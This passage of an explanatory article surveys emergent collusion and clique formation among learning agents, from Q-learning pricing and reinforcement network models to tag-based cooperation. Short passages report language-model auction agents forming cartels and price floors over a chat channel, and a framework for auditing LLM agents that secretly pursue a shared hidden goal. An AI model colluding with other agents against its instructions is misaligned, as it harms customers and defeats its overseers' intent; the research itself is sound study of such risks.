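# Emergent collusion and clique formation in populations of learning agents

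## What counts as collusion and as a clique among learning agents

Emergent collusion and clique formation are two patterns that can appear when computer programs learn while interacting with one another. In collusion, some programs learn to cooperate at the expense of others, such as customers who pay the prices the programs set. In clique formation, some programs come to deal mostly with one another and neglect the rest. Nobody programs either pattern in. Economists have looked for such patterns in pricing software, philosophers and mathematicians in small models of how social networks form, and computer scientists in game-playing programs and, more recently, in groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots. These fields use some of the same words differently, especially "collusion".

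A learning agent is a program whose behaviour changes with experience. It can learn from reward by trying an action, receiving a number such as a profit or a score, and becoming more likely to repeat actions that brought high numbers. It can also learn by comparing its earnings with another agent's and copying the other's behaviour if the other earned more, so a habit can spread through a population without any agent working out why it succeeds. A language model can also learn from its conversation history. It reads a transcript of the earlier rounds before each move, and may act differently after a history of kept promises than after a history of broken ones. This learning is lost if the transcript is deleted, because the model's internal numbers haven't changed.

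### Two games, played once and played again

Most of the experiments use games in the game theorist's sense, in which each player picks an action and the combination of actions determines everyone's payoff. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such settings by their rewards. In a cooperative game all agents share one reward, in a competitive game one agent's gain is another's loss, and in a mixed-motive game each agent has its own reward and has reasons to work both with and against the others. The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

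| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). So both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a combination of choices at which no player can do better by changing only its own choice). Two shops that sell the same book face roughly these payoffs, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other shop.

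The stag hunt has a different difficulty. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who expects its partner to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is always worth 3, so stag is the better choice on average only when p is above three quarters. A hunter that has found a reliable partner therefore has good reason to return to it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by defecting against a partner who reliably cooperates.

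When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, cooperating can be worth more than defecting. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so a payoff one round ahead is worth δ times its size and a payoff two rounds ahead is worth δ² times. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects, cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting whenever δ is one half or more. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) sets δ at 0.95 for its pricing agents. At that value, cooperation in the table above is worth 40 and defection 22.

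Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) states that repeated play can support virtually any average payoff in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Between firms, the threat that sustains such an equilibrium is usually a price war. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find a cooperative one.

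### The Q-learning rule

Many of the learners in the pricing experiments use Q-learning, a simple way of learning from reward. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and each action a it could take there. The number is its current estimate of all the discounted reward that will follow. After every move the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

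The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The reward just received is r, and s′ is the agent's new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for s′ across all available actions a′, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Arslan and colleagues use 0.15. With that rate and a discount factor of 0.95, if the old entry is 10, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the new situation is 12, the new entry is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 × 12), or 10.36.

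An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never discover better ones, so Q-learners also explore by acting at random with some small probability, which usually shrinks as training goes on. In Arslan and colleagues' design, it starts at 0.3.

The Q-learning rule does not refer to other agents. A rival affects the agent's learning through the rewards, and through the situation s if the designer includes the rival's last price in it. Without that price, the table has no separate entry for "my rival has just undercut me", so the agent cannot respond specifically to a price cut. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will, under modest conditions, learn the best policy. That guarantee is lost with several learners, because each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn. In mixed-motive games, the rule can then cycle and never settle.

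### Definitions of collusion

Cooperation is the broadest of these terms. It means that agents act so that together they do better than they would have separately. Whether it is desirable depends on how it affects those whose payoffs the game leaves out. Two hunters who kill a stag together need not harm anyone else, but when the two bookshops solve their prisoner's dilemma by both keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

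Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They grant that the word has no universal definition and that it usually means secretive cooperation at the expense of others. Their definition is looser because it does not require the agents to be rivals or to have intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program. Agents with the same interest can collude if that interest conflicts with what people wanted of them. They also keep the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not, but they doubt that it will remain valid for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours.

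Economists have mostly used a narrower definition. The economist Joseph Harrington, whom Cho and Williams (2024) quote with approval in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, says that firms collude when their strategies "embody a reward–punishment scheme", which rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. In repeated-game theory, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains, the punishment must make departing unprofitable, and the threat must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is the punisher's best course given the scheme. High prices alone do not qualify, since two programs may charge too much simply because they learned badly and missed a profitable price cut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, argued that their Q-learners did punish departures. Cho and Williams,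 by contrast, ruled out every channel for collusion in their model and still got collusive prices, so they do not call the result collusion.

Other authors drop the requirement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, however it came about. American law, by contrast, requires an express agreement under the current but disputed reading, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains. Harrington therefore argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that programs which choose pricing rules without human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against cartels.

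Collusion here means cooperation within a set of agents that harms others or defeats the agents' instructions. This broad definition is practical for a comparison that ranges from simple pricing algorithms to chatbots. Its drawback is that it leaves unclear whether two learners that have merely drifted to a high price are cooperating, though customers pay the same either way. Checking whether the learners punish each other for deviating remains one of the better ways to examine that question.

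### Cliques, alliances and favouritism

A clique is a subset of a population whose members interact with or favour one another and neglect everyone else. If three of six traders trade only among themselves, the other three may lose nothing, provided they can trade with each other just as well. But they lose a lot if the closed group holds the only supply of something they need. Evidence that a clique exists is therefore not enough to show that it harms outsiders.

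In an alliance, two or more agents help each other against others, even though each could gain by betraying its ally. For example, in a three-player board game about territory, two players might leave their shared border unguarded so that both can attack the third, who loses. Either ally could invade the other's undefended land at any moment, and this temptation distinguishes an alliance from a team that shares one score.

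In-group favouritism means treating agents that share one's label, model or team better than others. For example, an agent with a blue tag might divide ten units between two strangers, giving seven to the blue one and three to the red one, although the tags are unrelated to anything either stranger has done. This can happen without any return of favours and without a clique, since the blue agent may meet red and blue agents equally often.

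### What makes a pattern emergent

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it and none of the parts does on its own. Their example is a termite colony, which builds a mound that no single termite could. Applied to collusion and cliques, this gives two conditions: nobody instructed the agents to behave this way, and they are not directly rewarded for it. Four agents that share a single team score and learn to help each other fail the second condition, because their designer rewarded them for helping. The pricing agents of Arslan and colleagues meet both conditions, because each maximises its own firm's profit and has no instruction to collude.

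Experiments with language models are often less clear-cut. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each agent's only stated goal was to maximise its own cumulative profit, and models from several developers used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set price floors. No prompt mentioned cartels, so the cartels were emergent, but the conditions for them were less so. The experimenters supplied the channel and told the agents to act purely as execution algorithms, which strongly pushed them towards profit and away from any scruple.

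In *Colosseum*, a framework for testing groups of language models, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) turn the first condition into a formula. They describe an agent as if it maximised (1 − λ) times the score of the assigned task plus λ times the score of a hidden goal that it shares with a few others. At λ = 0 the agent pursues only the assigned task, and at λ = 1 it ignores that task. Collusion is "unprompted" when the instructions imply λ = 0 but the agents' conduct implies a higher value. λ is the auditor's summary of how the agents talk and act, not a number the models compute. Talking in private is not in itself collusion. For example, Nakamura and colleagues print a message from a private channel in which an agent proposes that the pair avoid duplicating each other's work, and they treat its language as close to benign.

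### Three measures

Researchers detect a clique by counting how often agents choose each partner and comparing the count with chance. An agent that picks at random among nine others picks each of them about 11% of the time. An agent that picks the same partner 60% of the time does so at more than five times the chance rate. A few repeat choices in a short run do not prove that a clique exists, because random choices also produce repeats. Nine random picks among nine partners land on nine different partners less than once in a thousand tries.

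Changing an agent's partner tests whether its habits work only with familiar partners. Self-play pairs an agent with the partners it trained with, and cross-play pairs it with partners from a separate training run. If payoffs drop sharply in cross-play, the agents have probably settled on a private convention, such as which of several identical levers to pull. Hammond and colleagues give a related example with two versions of the language model GPT-3.5, one trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, under Indian rules. Paired with each other, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failures came from mismatched conventions rather than hostility. A gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to identify its cause. Arslan and colleagues found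 such a gap among their pricing agents and say that they cannot separate adaptation to one partner from a general drop in payoffs when agents meet any new partner.

The remaining measure compares the agents' joint payoff with the outcome that competition or their instructions should have produced. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the pair earns 2 in total at the Nash equilibrium and 4 if both cooperate, and the measure is where the learners end up between the two. When the agents have a common task, the comparison uses their score on that task. Nakamura and colleagues count a coalition as collusive if F(x*) − F(x) is at least some chosen threshold, where F is the task score, x is what the group did with the coalition in it and x* is what the same procedure yields without collusion. Pricing studies use a profit level Δ, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at joint monopoly. Random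 play in the market of Arslan and colleagues scores 0.38 on that scale, so a payoff above the competitive level must also be compared with the payoff of agents that have learned nothing.

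## Cliques that form when agents revisit whoever rewarded them

An agent that keeps going back to whoever treated it well can end up in a clique even when everyone would have treated it equally well. Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) showed how this happens in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, using models small enough that they could prove most of what happens in them. In the simplest models, agents choose only whom to visit, not how to act.

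### Who gets the reward

In the first model, Friends I, each agent i keeps a weight w(i, j) for every other agent j. All weights start at 1. In each round every agent visits one other, and agent i picks agent j with probability

P(i visits j) = w(i, j) / (sum of i's weights on all the others)

Every host gives every visitor a reward of 1, which the visitor adds to its weight on that host. The host's own weights don't change. Take four agents, A, B, C and D. At first A has weight 1 on each of the others and visits each with probability 1/3. If A visits B, its weights on B, C and D become 2, 1 and 1, so the chance of a repeat visit is 2/4. After a second visit to B, it would be 3/5. Later visits change the probabilities less, because each adds 1 to a larger total.

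Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one ball of each colour, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportions of the colours settle down, but nobody can predict their final values. In Friends I, each agent's visiting frequencies also settle down, and every possible set of frequencies is equally likely. Skyrms and Pemantle describe a run of 1,000 rounds in which one agent came to visit another more than half the time. A count of repeat visits would show this preference, but it came only from the luck of the first few rounds, and the favoured agent did not return the visits.

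In Friends II the host gets a reward of 1 as well. When A visits B, A's weight on B and B's weight on A both go up by 1. Visit frequencies still settle at random values, but in the long run A visits B as often as B visits A. With only three agents, every frequency must therefore be one half. If A and B visit each other with frequency a, each visits C with frequency 1 − a. C must visit each of them equally often in return, so 2(1 − a) = 1. The simulations converged slowly. In about one run in ten, two of the three agents were still visiting the third nearly all the time after 1,000 rounds, and Skyrms and Pemantle calculate that such lopsided patterns can last well beyond a million rounds.

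In the reverse model, every visit penalises the visitor. The agents then avoid whomever they visited last and end up visiting everyone equally often, even if they started with favourites. Rewarding visits, by contrast, creates favourites even when agents start with none. These favourites don't amount to cliques, because in Friends I an agent with a strong preference for one host still visits all the others from time to time.

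### When old rewards fade

Cliques appear once the agents forget. The forgetting rate x is the share of past reinforcement that an agent loses at each step, so the update becomes

w(i, j) ← (1 − x) · w(i, j) + reward

Suppose that A, starting from equal weights, visits B ten times in a row. Without forgetting, the chance that it visits C or D next is 2/13, or 15%. After fifty visits in a row it is 2/53, or about 4%. These chances shrink so slowly that their sum over all future rounds is infinite, so A will certainly visit C or D at some point. With x = 0.1, A's weights on C and D lose a tenth of their value in every round, so the chance is 9% after ten visits and about one in a thousand after fifty. The sum is now finite, which leaves a real chance that A never visits C or D again. If it does, it will sooner or later begin another run of visits to one agent, which may also be permanent, and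 eventually one of these runs will be.

In Friends I with forgetting, every agent ends up visiting a single host for ever. The visits need not be mutual: A may visit only B while B visits only C. In Friends II visits are mutual, and Skyrms and Pemantle proved that the population always divides into pairs and stars. The members of a pair visit only each other. In a star, the central agent keeps visiting all the others, who visit only the centre. A link between two agents eventually fades if both have another partner. Five agents can end up as a pair and a star of three, or as one star of five. In the simulations pairs were by far the most common outcome, and which pairs formed depended on the early rounds.

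These pairs are cliques, although nobody loses by them, since any other host would have given the same reward. They can also survive some random visits, which Skyrms and Pemantle introduced by giving each agent a small probability of choosing its host at random. Without forgetting, any amount of this noise eventually spreads the visits evenly, and the same happens if forgetting is much weaker than the noise. If the noise is very small compared with the forgetting, the population spends nearly all its time in pairs, with one star of three when the number of agents is odd. Larger stars disappear because two of their outer members can meet by accident, settle into a pair and leave the centre. Turning pairs back into a larger star takes more than one accident at a time.

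### Three's Company

*Network formation by reinforcement learning* (Pemantle and Skyrms, 2003) moves from pairs to groups of three with a model called Three's Company. In every round, each agent calls on two others to form a trio. The chance that agent i picks j and k is proportional to the product of the pair weights w(i, j) and w(i, k). (The paper's displayed formula also multiplies in the weight between j and k, but its explanation in words and later calculations use only the first two.) Each pair weight then loses a share x of its old value and gains 1 for every trio that contains the pair. An agent takes part in the trio it called and any trios that others called it into.

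Pemantle and Skyrms call a trio a "temporary collusion". In the companion paper, *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* (2003), they give price fixing as an example of what its members might be doing. But the model contains no customers or other victims, so it can explain how a closed group arises but not what the group does to outsiders.

With six agents, each agent has ten possible pairs of partners and, if its weights are equal, picks each pair with probability 1/10. Pemantle and Skyrms ran 1,000 trials of up to a million rounds at several forgetting rates. The middle column below shows the share of a weight that remains after ten rounds if it isn't reinforced.

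| Forgetting rate x | Weight left after ten rounds | Trials (of 1,000) that split into two closed trios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 994 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 13 |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 0 |

In trials where the population did not split, all six agents were still well connected at the end. In larger populations with x = 0.5, agents formed closed groups of three, four and five. Cliques appear to need rapid forgetting, with a threshold somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4.

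Pemantle and Skyrms proved that with six or more agents and any forgetting rate strictly between 0 and 1, however small, the population always ends up in closed groups of three, four or five. Within a group, every member keeps choosing every other member, and after some point no one visits anyone outside it again. Any division into groups of these sizes can occur, so twelve agents might form four groups of three, three groups of four, or one group of each size.

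The proof extends the argument about A and B. Once a group has gone a round without any call across its boundary, the weights across that boundary shrink by a factor of (1 − x) per round, while the members keep renewing the weights inside. The chances of another outside call add up to a finite number, so the group has at least some fixed chance of staying closed for good. If a group of six or more stayed connected forever, its members would repeatedly all hold some weight on each other. Each time, there would be a fixed chance that they divide into two sets of at least three, with every agent calling only within its own set. Because this chance keeps recurring, the group eventually splits. Five agents can't split like this because one part would have fewer than three members, too few to form a trio.

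### Why the simulations contradicted the theorem

The theorem gives the eventual outcome but not how long it takes, which the companion paper addresses. For any population of six or more, there is a constant c such that, with at least some fixed probability, all the agents are still playing with one another after exp(c/x) rounds. The waiting time therefore grows exponentially as forgetting gets slower.

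This happens because small imbalances in a well-connected population tend to shrink. Suppose that, among six agents, one pair's weight is 1% above all the others. By the calculation in the companion paper, that pair can expect only 0.4% more new reinforcement than the rest, so its lead shrinks on average. To break away, a trio needs a run of luck that lasts until its weights on outsiders have faded, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/x. Each lucky round has a probability below one, and these probabilities multiply, so the longer the run needed, the less likely it is.

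Fast forgetting shortens the run and also makes each round of it more likely. If six agents with all weights equal to the long-run average happen to split into two trios for one round, each agent's probability of repeating its trio rises from 10% to 34% at x = 0.5, but only to 17% at x = 0.2.

If a split is equally likely in every round, the simulation counts give a rough estimate of the average wait. At x = 0.4, 994 splits in 1,000 trials imply about 200,000 rounds, and at x = 0.3, 13 splits imply about 76 million. Continuing the exponential to x = 0.2 gives around ten trillion. This extrapolation rests on only two points, and Pemantle and Skyrms could not calculate c for this model, though they could for a simpler one with a single varying quantity. Even so, a wait anywhere near that long would explain why a million rounds at x = 0.2 produced no splits.

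They conclude that for practical purposes the medium run matters more than the limit, which may never arrive. A forgetting rate of 0.5 is high, though not unheard of in psychological experiments, and even 0.2 is higher than most economic models assume. On these numbers, we would not see cliques form in a population whose members all reward each other equally well and forget slowly. According to the companion paper, however, the population behaves for a very long time as if there were no forgetting, then abruptly splits into closed groups, so the absence of cliques so far does not guarantee that none will form.

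### Hunting with the wrong partners

In the three-player stag hunt of Pemantle and Skyrms, unlike in the models so far, some partners are better than others. Half the agents always hunt hare and half always hunt stag. A hare hunter earns 3 in any trio. A stag hunter earns 4 if both its companions are stag hunters, and otherwise nothing. Agents choose trios as in Three's Company and add their earnings to their weights.

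Stag hunters found each other quickly. With six agents of each type and a forgetting rate of x = 0.5, the chance that a stag hunter visited a hare hunter usually fell below half a percent within 25 rounds, and always by round 50. The same held for every forgetting rate down to 0.1. Even at x = 0.001, when agents forget almost nothing, 200 rounds were enough. A stag hunter earns nothing in a trio with a hare hunter, so its weights on hare hunters never grow, and it doesn't need a lucky streak to stop visiting them. Stag hunters took much longer to split into small closed groups. Among themselves they are just playing Three's Company, and the groups took about 100,000 rounds to form at x = 0.5 and about a million at x = 0.4.

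Hare hunters had more trouble. A hare hunter earns 3 regardless of its companions, but it still raises its weight on them. It can get stuck visiting two stag hunters that never visit it, or two hare hunters can get stuck visiting the same stag hunter. After 10,000 rounds, at least one hare hunter was still interacting with stag hunters in 384 of 1,000 trials at x = 0.5. The number fell to 217 at x = 0.4, 74 at 0.3, 6 at 0.2 and none at 0.1.

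Hare hunters who forget slowly can shift towards visiting each other because they return each other's visits. When one hare hunter visits another, both increase the weight they give each other, so the second becomes more likely to visit back, which increases both weights again. Stag hunters have stopped visiting hare hunters, so only the hare hunter's visits strengthen those links. On average, a hare hunter's weight therefore moves towards other hare hunters, unless the hare hunter locks on to someone first. Fast forgetting leaves too little time for this shift.

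The stuck hare hunter loses nothing by its mistake, since it still gets its hare. The other hare hunters lose the visits they would have received. In reality the stag hunter would probably lose something too, because useless visitors would take up its time. In the model, though, it can join any number of trios in a round, a feature that Skyrms and Pemantle had already called a weakness in their earlier two-player stag hunt.

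The model's other omissions matter more for cliques. Agents cannot refuse visitors, so no one is deliberately excluded. They exchange no messages and learn nothing about third parties. The basic rule also cannot handle losses, because a large enough loss would make a weight negative and the visiting probabilities meaningless. Skyrms and Pemantle considered a version that allows negative payoffs by making the chance of a visit grow exponentially with the weight. But under that rule agents lock on to a partner even if they forget nothing, and Skyrms and Pemantle left open whether a realistic and tractable model could avoid this. The model also omits betrayal, and studying agents that learn when to betray an ally requires richer games.

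### When strategies change along with the links

Hunters that never change type can only sort themselves into groups. Skyrms and Pemantle first tried letting them switch in a two-player stag hunt, where a stag hunter earns 1 with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter always earns 0.75. In each round, a hunter switched with probability q to whichever type had earned the most in the previous round. At q = 0.1, after 1,000 rounds, everyone was hunting hare in 78% of the runs and stag in 22%. At q = 0.01, everyone was hunting stag in 71% of the runs.

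When types change slowly, the stag hunters have time to find each other first. Once they meet only each other, hunting stag is no longer risky and earns more than hunting hare, so the hare hunters switch. When types change quickly, the stag hunters are still meeting others at random, and hunting hare looks safer. Larger starting weights had the same effect as faster type changes. When each agent began with a weight of 1,000 on every other agent, a single reward hardly changed its preferences, and fewer than 1% of the runs ended with everyone hunting stag at either value of q.

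Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, contrasts this with an earlier result by Kandori, Mailath and Rob. In their model, everyone plays against the whole population and occasionally changes type at random. As these random changes become rare, the population spends almost all its time at the less risky choice, hunting hare. So the freedom to pick partners makes the better outcome reachable, and the separation between groups protects the cooperators inside. It also helps that the stag hunters take nothing from anyone else.

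Later models give agents more control over their links. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008), agents can end a relationship and start a new one. Each pair has two weighted links, one in each direction, and a link involving a defector is much more likely to break than one between two cooperators.

*Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013) models Q-learners that choose a partner and an action together. Agents earn reward only to the extent that they choose each other, so an agent can be left with nobody to play with. When the agents do not explore, the stable networks consist of stars, and smaller stars are more common. The smallest star is a pair, and three agents can settle into a pair that leaves the third out. Above a critical exploration rate, the network in which everyone plays equally with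 everyone becomes stable instead. Enough random visiting also prevents cliques in the noisy version of Friends II.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent that still has a partner defects, even when two agents pair up and exclude the third. Kianercy and Galstyan's agents keep no record of what a partner did last time, so they cannot reward or punish it. They also use the same action towards every partner, so they cannot cooperate with a friend while cheating an outsider. Kianercy and Galstyan note this limitation, but add that a separate strategy for each partner would also be unrealistic because it would demand too much of the agents.

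*Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of groups forming while behaviour is still changing. Up to 100 agents play a signalling game in pairs. One agent sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, and the other sees only the signal and must choose the action that fits the state. Both earn more if the action is right. The signals have no meaning at the start. The agents learn both what to signal and whom to visit by the reinforcement rule of Skyrms and Pemantle, with a forgetting rate of 1% or 2% and an equally small rate of random choices.

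Agents that started with uniform weights formed separate groups. After a million rounds, they put 99.7% of their visiting weight on agents whose signalling was compatible with their own. No groups formed when Fulker and colleagues switched off partner learning. When they made partner learning ten times faster, all three possible kinds of group appeared together in 94.3% of populations, up from 40%, because agents could settle into visiting only compatible partners before everyone converged on one code.

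These groups formed at a far lower forgetting rate than the one at which Three's Company produced no split in a million rounds. The two results are consistent, because an agent in the signalling game gets a smaller reward with a partner that uses the wrong code. As with the stag hunters, differences in reward split the agents into groups, so no long run of luck is necessary. Inside a group, where all compatible partners give the same reward, Fulker and colleagues found no permanent pairs. Most agents had a strong favourite at any given moment, but the favourite kept changing.

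In 87% of the populations, at least one group was of a kind Fulker and colleagues call a hybrid. A member of such a group might send red for the first state but, on receiving red, act as if it meant the second. It can't communicate with a copy of itself, but it communicates perfectly with an agent whose habits are the reverse. A hybrid group therefore has two halves, and members visit the other half and almost never their own. Newcomers could join these groups. When the researchers added one untrained agent to an established population, under some conditions it joined a hybrid group as often as the group's share of the population would predict. But an eavesdropper who sees only the signals learns nothing from them, because red means opposite things depending on which half of the group sent it.

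## Favouring agents that carry the same label

The agents in Skyrms and Pemantle's models learn which partners are rewarding, which works only if they meet the same partners again. In a large population where two agents rarely meet twice, agents can still treat others differently based on a visible label. The label can be arbitrary, like those experimenters later gave to language models. If agents copy both the behaviour and the label of whoever earns more, those that share a label may come to help each other and refuse to help everyone else.

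### Tags and tolerance

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with two numbers. An agent's tag t lies between 0 and 1, and everyone can see it. Its tolerance T, which is zero or more, sets how different another agent's tag may be before the agent refuses to help. Agent A helps agent B only if

|t(A) − t(B)| ≤ T(A)

When agent A helps another agent, A's payoff falls by 0.1 and the other agent's rises by 1. If A has tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.02, it helps an agent with tag 0.41 but not one with tag 0.45. If the agent at 0.41 has a tolerance of only 0.005, it benefits from A's help but won't help A in return.

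In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help, each time a randomly chosen other agent. It then compares its total earnings with those of one random agent and, if that agent earned more, copies its tag and tolerance. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of drawing a new random tag and a separate 10% chance of a small random change in tolerance. Agents remember nothing about each other, and helping doesn't make an agent more likely to receive help, so reciprocity plays no part.

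Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. This is not far below the most one could expect, because a tenth of the agents draw new tags in each generation, so both agents have kept their tags in only about 81% of random pairs.

At the start, tags and tolerances are random and agents help in about 67% of encounters. Agents with low tolerance receive help from tolerant agents and give little, so they do best and others copy them. In one typical run, the helping rate fell to 43% by generation 70. But by chance a few agents with low tolerance also had similar tags. They helped each other and earned more, so others copied them, until 75–80% of the population had tags within one another's tolerance.

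Such a cluster doesn't last. Tolerance can't fall below zero, so random changes tend to push it up, from an average of 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 at its end. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation*, a 2003 paper that solves a simplified version, likewise traces the swings in tolerance to a surplus of random changes that raise it. Eventually an agent appears whose tag lies inside the cluster's range but whose tolerance is very low. It receives help from most agents but helps few. Others copy it, and a new cluster replaces the old one. Helping drops during each changeover and then recovers.

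The result depends on how often agents meet and how much a helper gives up. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, the rate was only 4.3%. With three chances, it stayed near 74% as long as the helper gave up no more than 0.3, then fell to 25% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

### Agents that could not refuse

The condition for helping forces agents with identical tags to help each other, because the difference between their tags is 0 and no tolerance can be lower than 0. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97% of its members had exactly the same tag, so nearly all of them had to help each other.

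*Does similarity breed cooperation?* (Roberts and Sherratt, 2002) repeated Riolo and colleagues' simulation but let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse to help anyone. The helping rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%. Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and free riders, which took help without giving it, spread through each cluster. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that Riolo and colleagues had built cooperation between similar agents into the model.

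Riolo and colleagues reproduced this collapse but blamed it on how easily agents in the modified model became permanent refusers. An agent with a tolerance near zero had about an even chance of becoming one whenever its tolerance changed. When Riolo and colleagues made such changes less common, or let a separate yes-or-no trait control refusal, cooperation emerged again. They agreed that free-riders can invade any single cluster, but argued that another cluster with more reliable helpers can take its place, so the population may still cooperate much of the time. In their reply, they gave no helping rates for these runs and said that the extent of cooperation depended on many factors. Their results show that the collapse isn't inevitable, but not how wide a range of conditions favours cooperation.

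Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt Riolo and colleagues' model. With two chances to help per generation, their agents at first helped 42.6% of the time, whereas Riolo and colleagues had reported 4.3%. The difference came from how the programs handled ties, in which the two agents being compared had earned the same amount. Edmonds and Hales had chosen between the two at random, but the published figures matched a program in which an agent kept its own tag and tolerance after a tie.

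Their other tests support Roberts and Sherratt. When they changed "at most T" to "less than T", so that an agent with zero tolerance could refuse its exact copies, helping fell to 0.0% in every condition. When they fixed every agent's tolerance at zero and broke ties at random, agents helped in 75.3% of encounters, slightly more than when tolerance was free to vary. Help between agents with merely similar tags therefore contributed almost nothing. Adding a very small error to the copying of tags, so that copies were no longer exact, cut the rate from 73.7% to 4.0%. They narrowed the original claim to say that compulsory help between agents with identical tags can sustain cooperation if groups with the same tag can copy themselves exactly.

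### Labels on a grid

In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) let agents with the same label refuse to cooperate with each other from the start. Each agent has one of four colours, a habit for dealing with its own colour and another for dealing with all others. This gives four strategies, and an agent's colour can be copied without its habits. The last column shows each strategy's share of the population at the end of the main simulation.

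| Strategy | Own colour | Other colours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent altruist (ethnocentric) | helps | refuses | 76% |
| Pure altruist | helps | helps | 13% |
| Egoist | refuses | refuses | 9% |
| Helper of other colours only | refuses | helps | 2% |

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites whose edges wrap around, so every site has four neighbours. In each round, a newcomer with random traits enters, and every pair of neighbours interacts. Each agent starts the round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers that chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. An offspring appears on an empty site next to its parent and inherits all three traits, each with a 0.5% chance of changing. Each agent then has a 10% chance of dying. Hammond and Axelrod describe births rather than learning, but an offspring has the same effect as a newcomer that copies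 a successful neighbour.

Suppose an empty site lies between a region of blue contingent altruists and a region of red egoists. A blue agent beside the site that exchanges help with two blue neighbours gains 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 percentage points, so it reproduces with probability 16%. The red agent opposite receives no help and stays at 12%, so blue is more likely to fill the site. A pure altruist on the border would also help any red neighbour, making that neighbour a stronger competitor for the space.

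Hammond and Axelrod then removed locality, labels or both. Without locality, agents met at random and offspring did not have to live near their parents. In the table, "altruists" includes both pure and contingent altruists, and the cost of helping is a third of the benefit unless stated otherwise.

| Version of the model | Altruists | Choices to help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither locality nor labels | 4.6% | 4.6% |
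| Labels only | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Locality only | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Both | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| Locality only, doubled cost | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Both, doubled cost | 68.0% | 56.1% |

Labels alone had little effect, because egoists accepted help from agents of the same colour without giving any. Fewer than a fifth of the agents practised in-group favouritism. Locality matters because it keeps offspring beside their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is usually a relative, and relatives usually have the same habits.

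At the lower cost, adding labels to locality produced more altruists but no more help, since most of these altruists refused to help other colours. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) found that more cooperation evolves in the model without groups, and that Hammond and Axelrod's results are sensitive to their assumptions about geography. Agents therefore cooperate without favouritism when the cost of helping is low, but favouritism matters when the cost is high. With locality alone, altruists made up at least half the population only if the cost was no more than 47% of the benefit, while labels raised that limit to 78%. When half of all interactions were random, labels also raised the share of altruists from 44% to 78%.

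### How much the help must be worth

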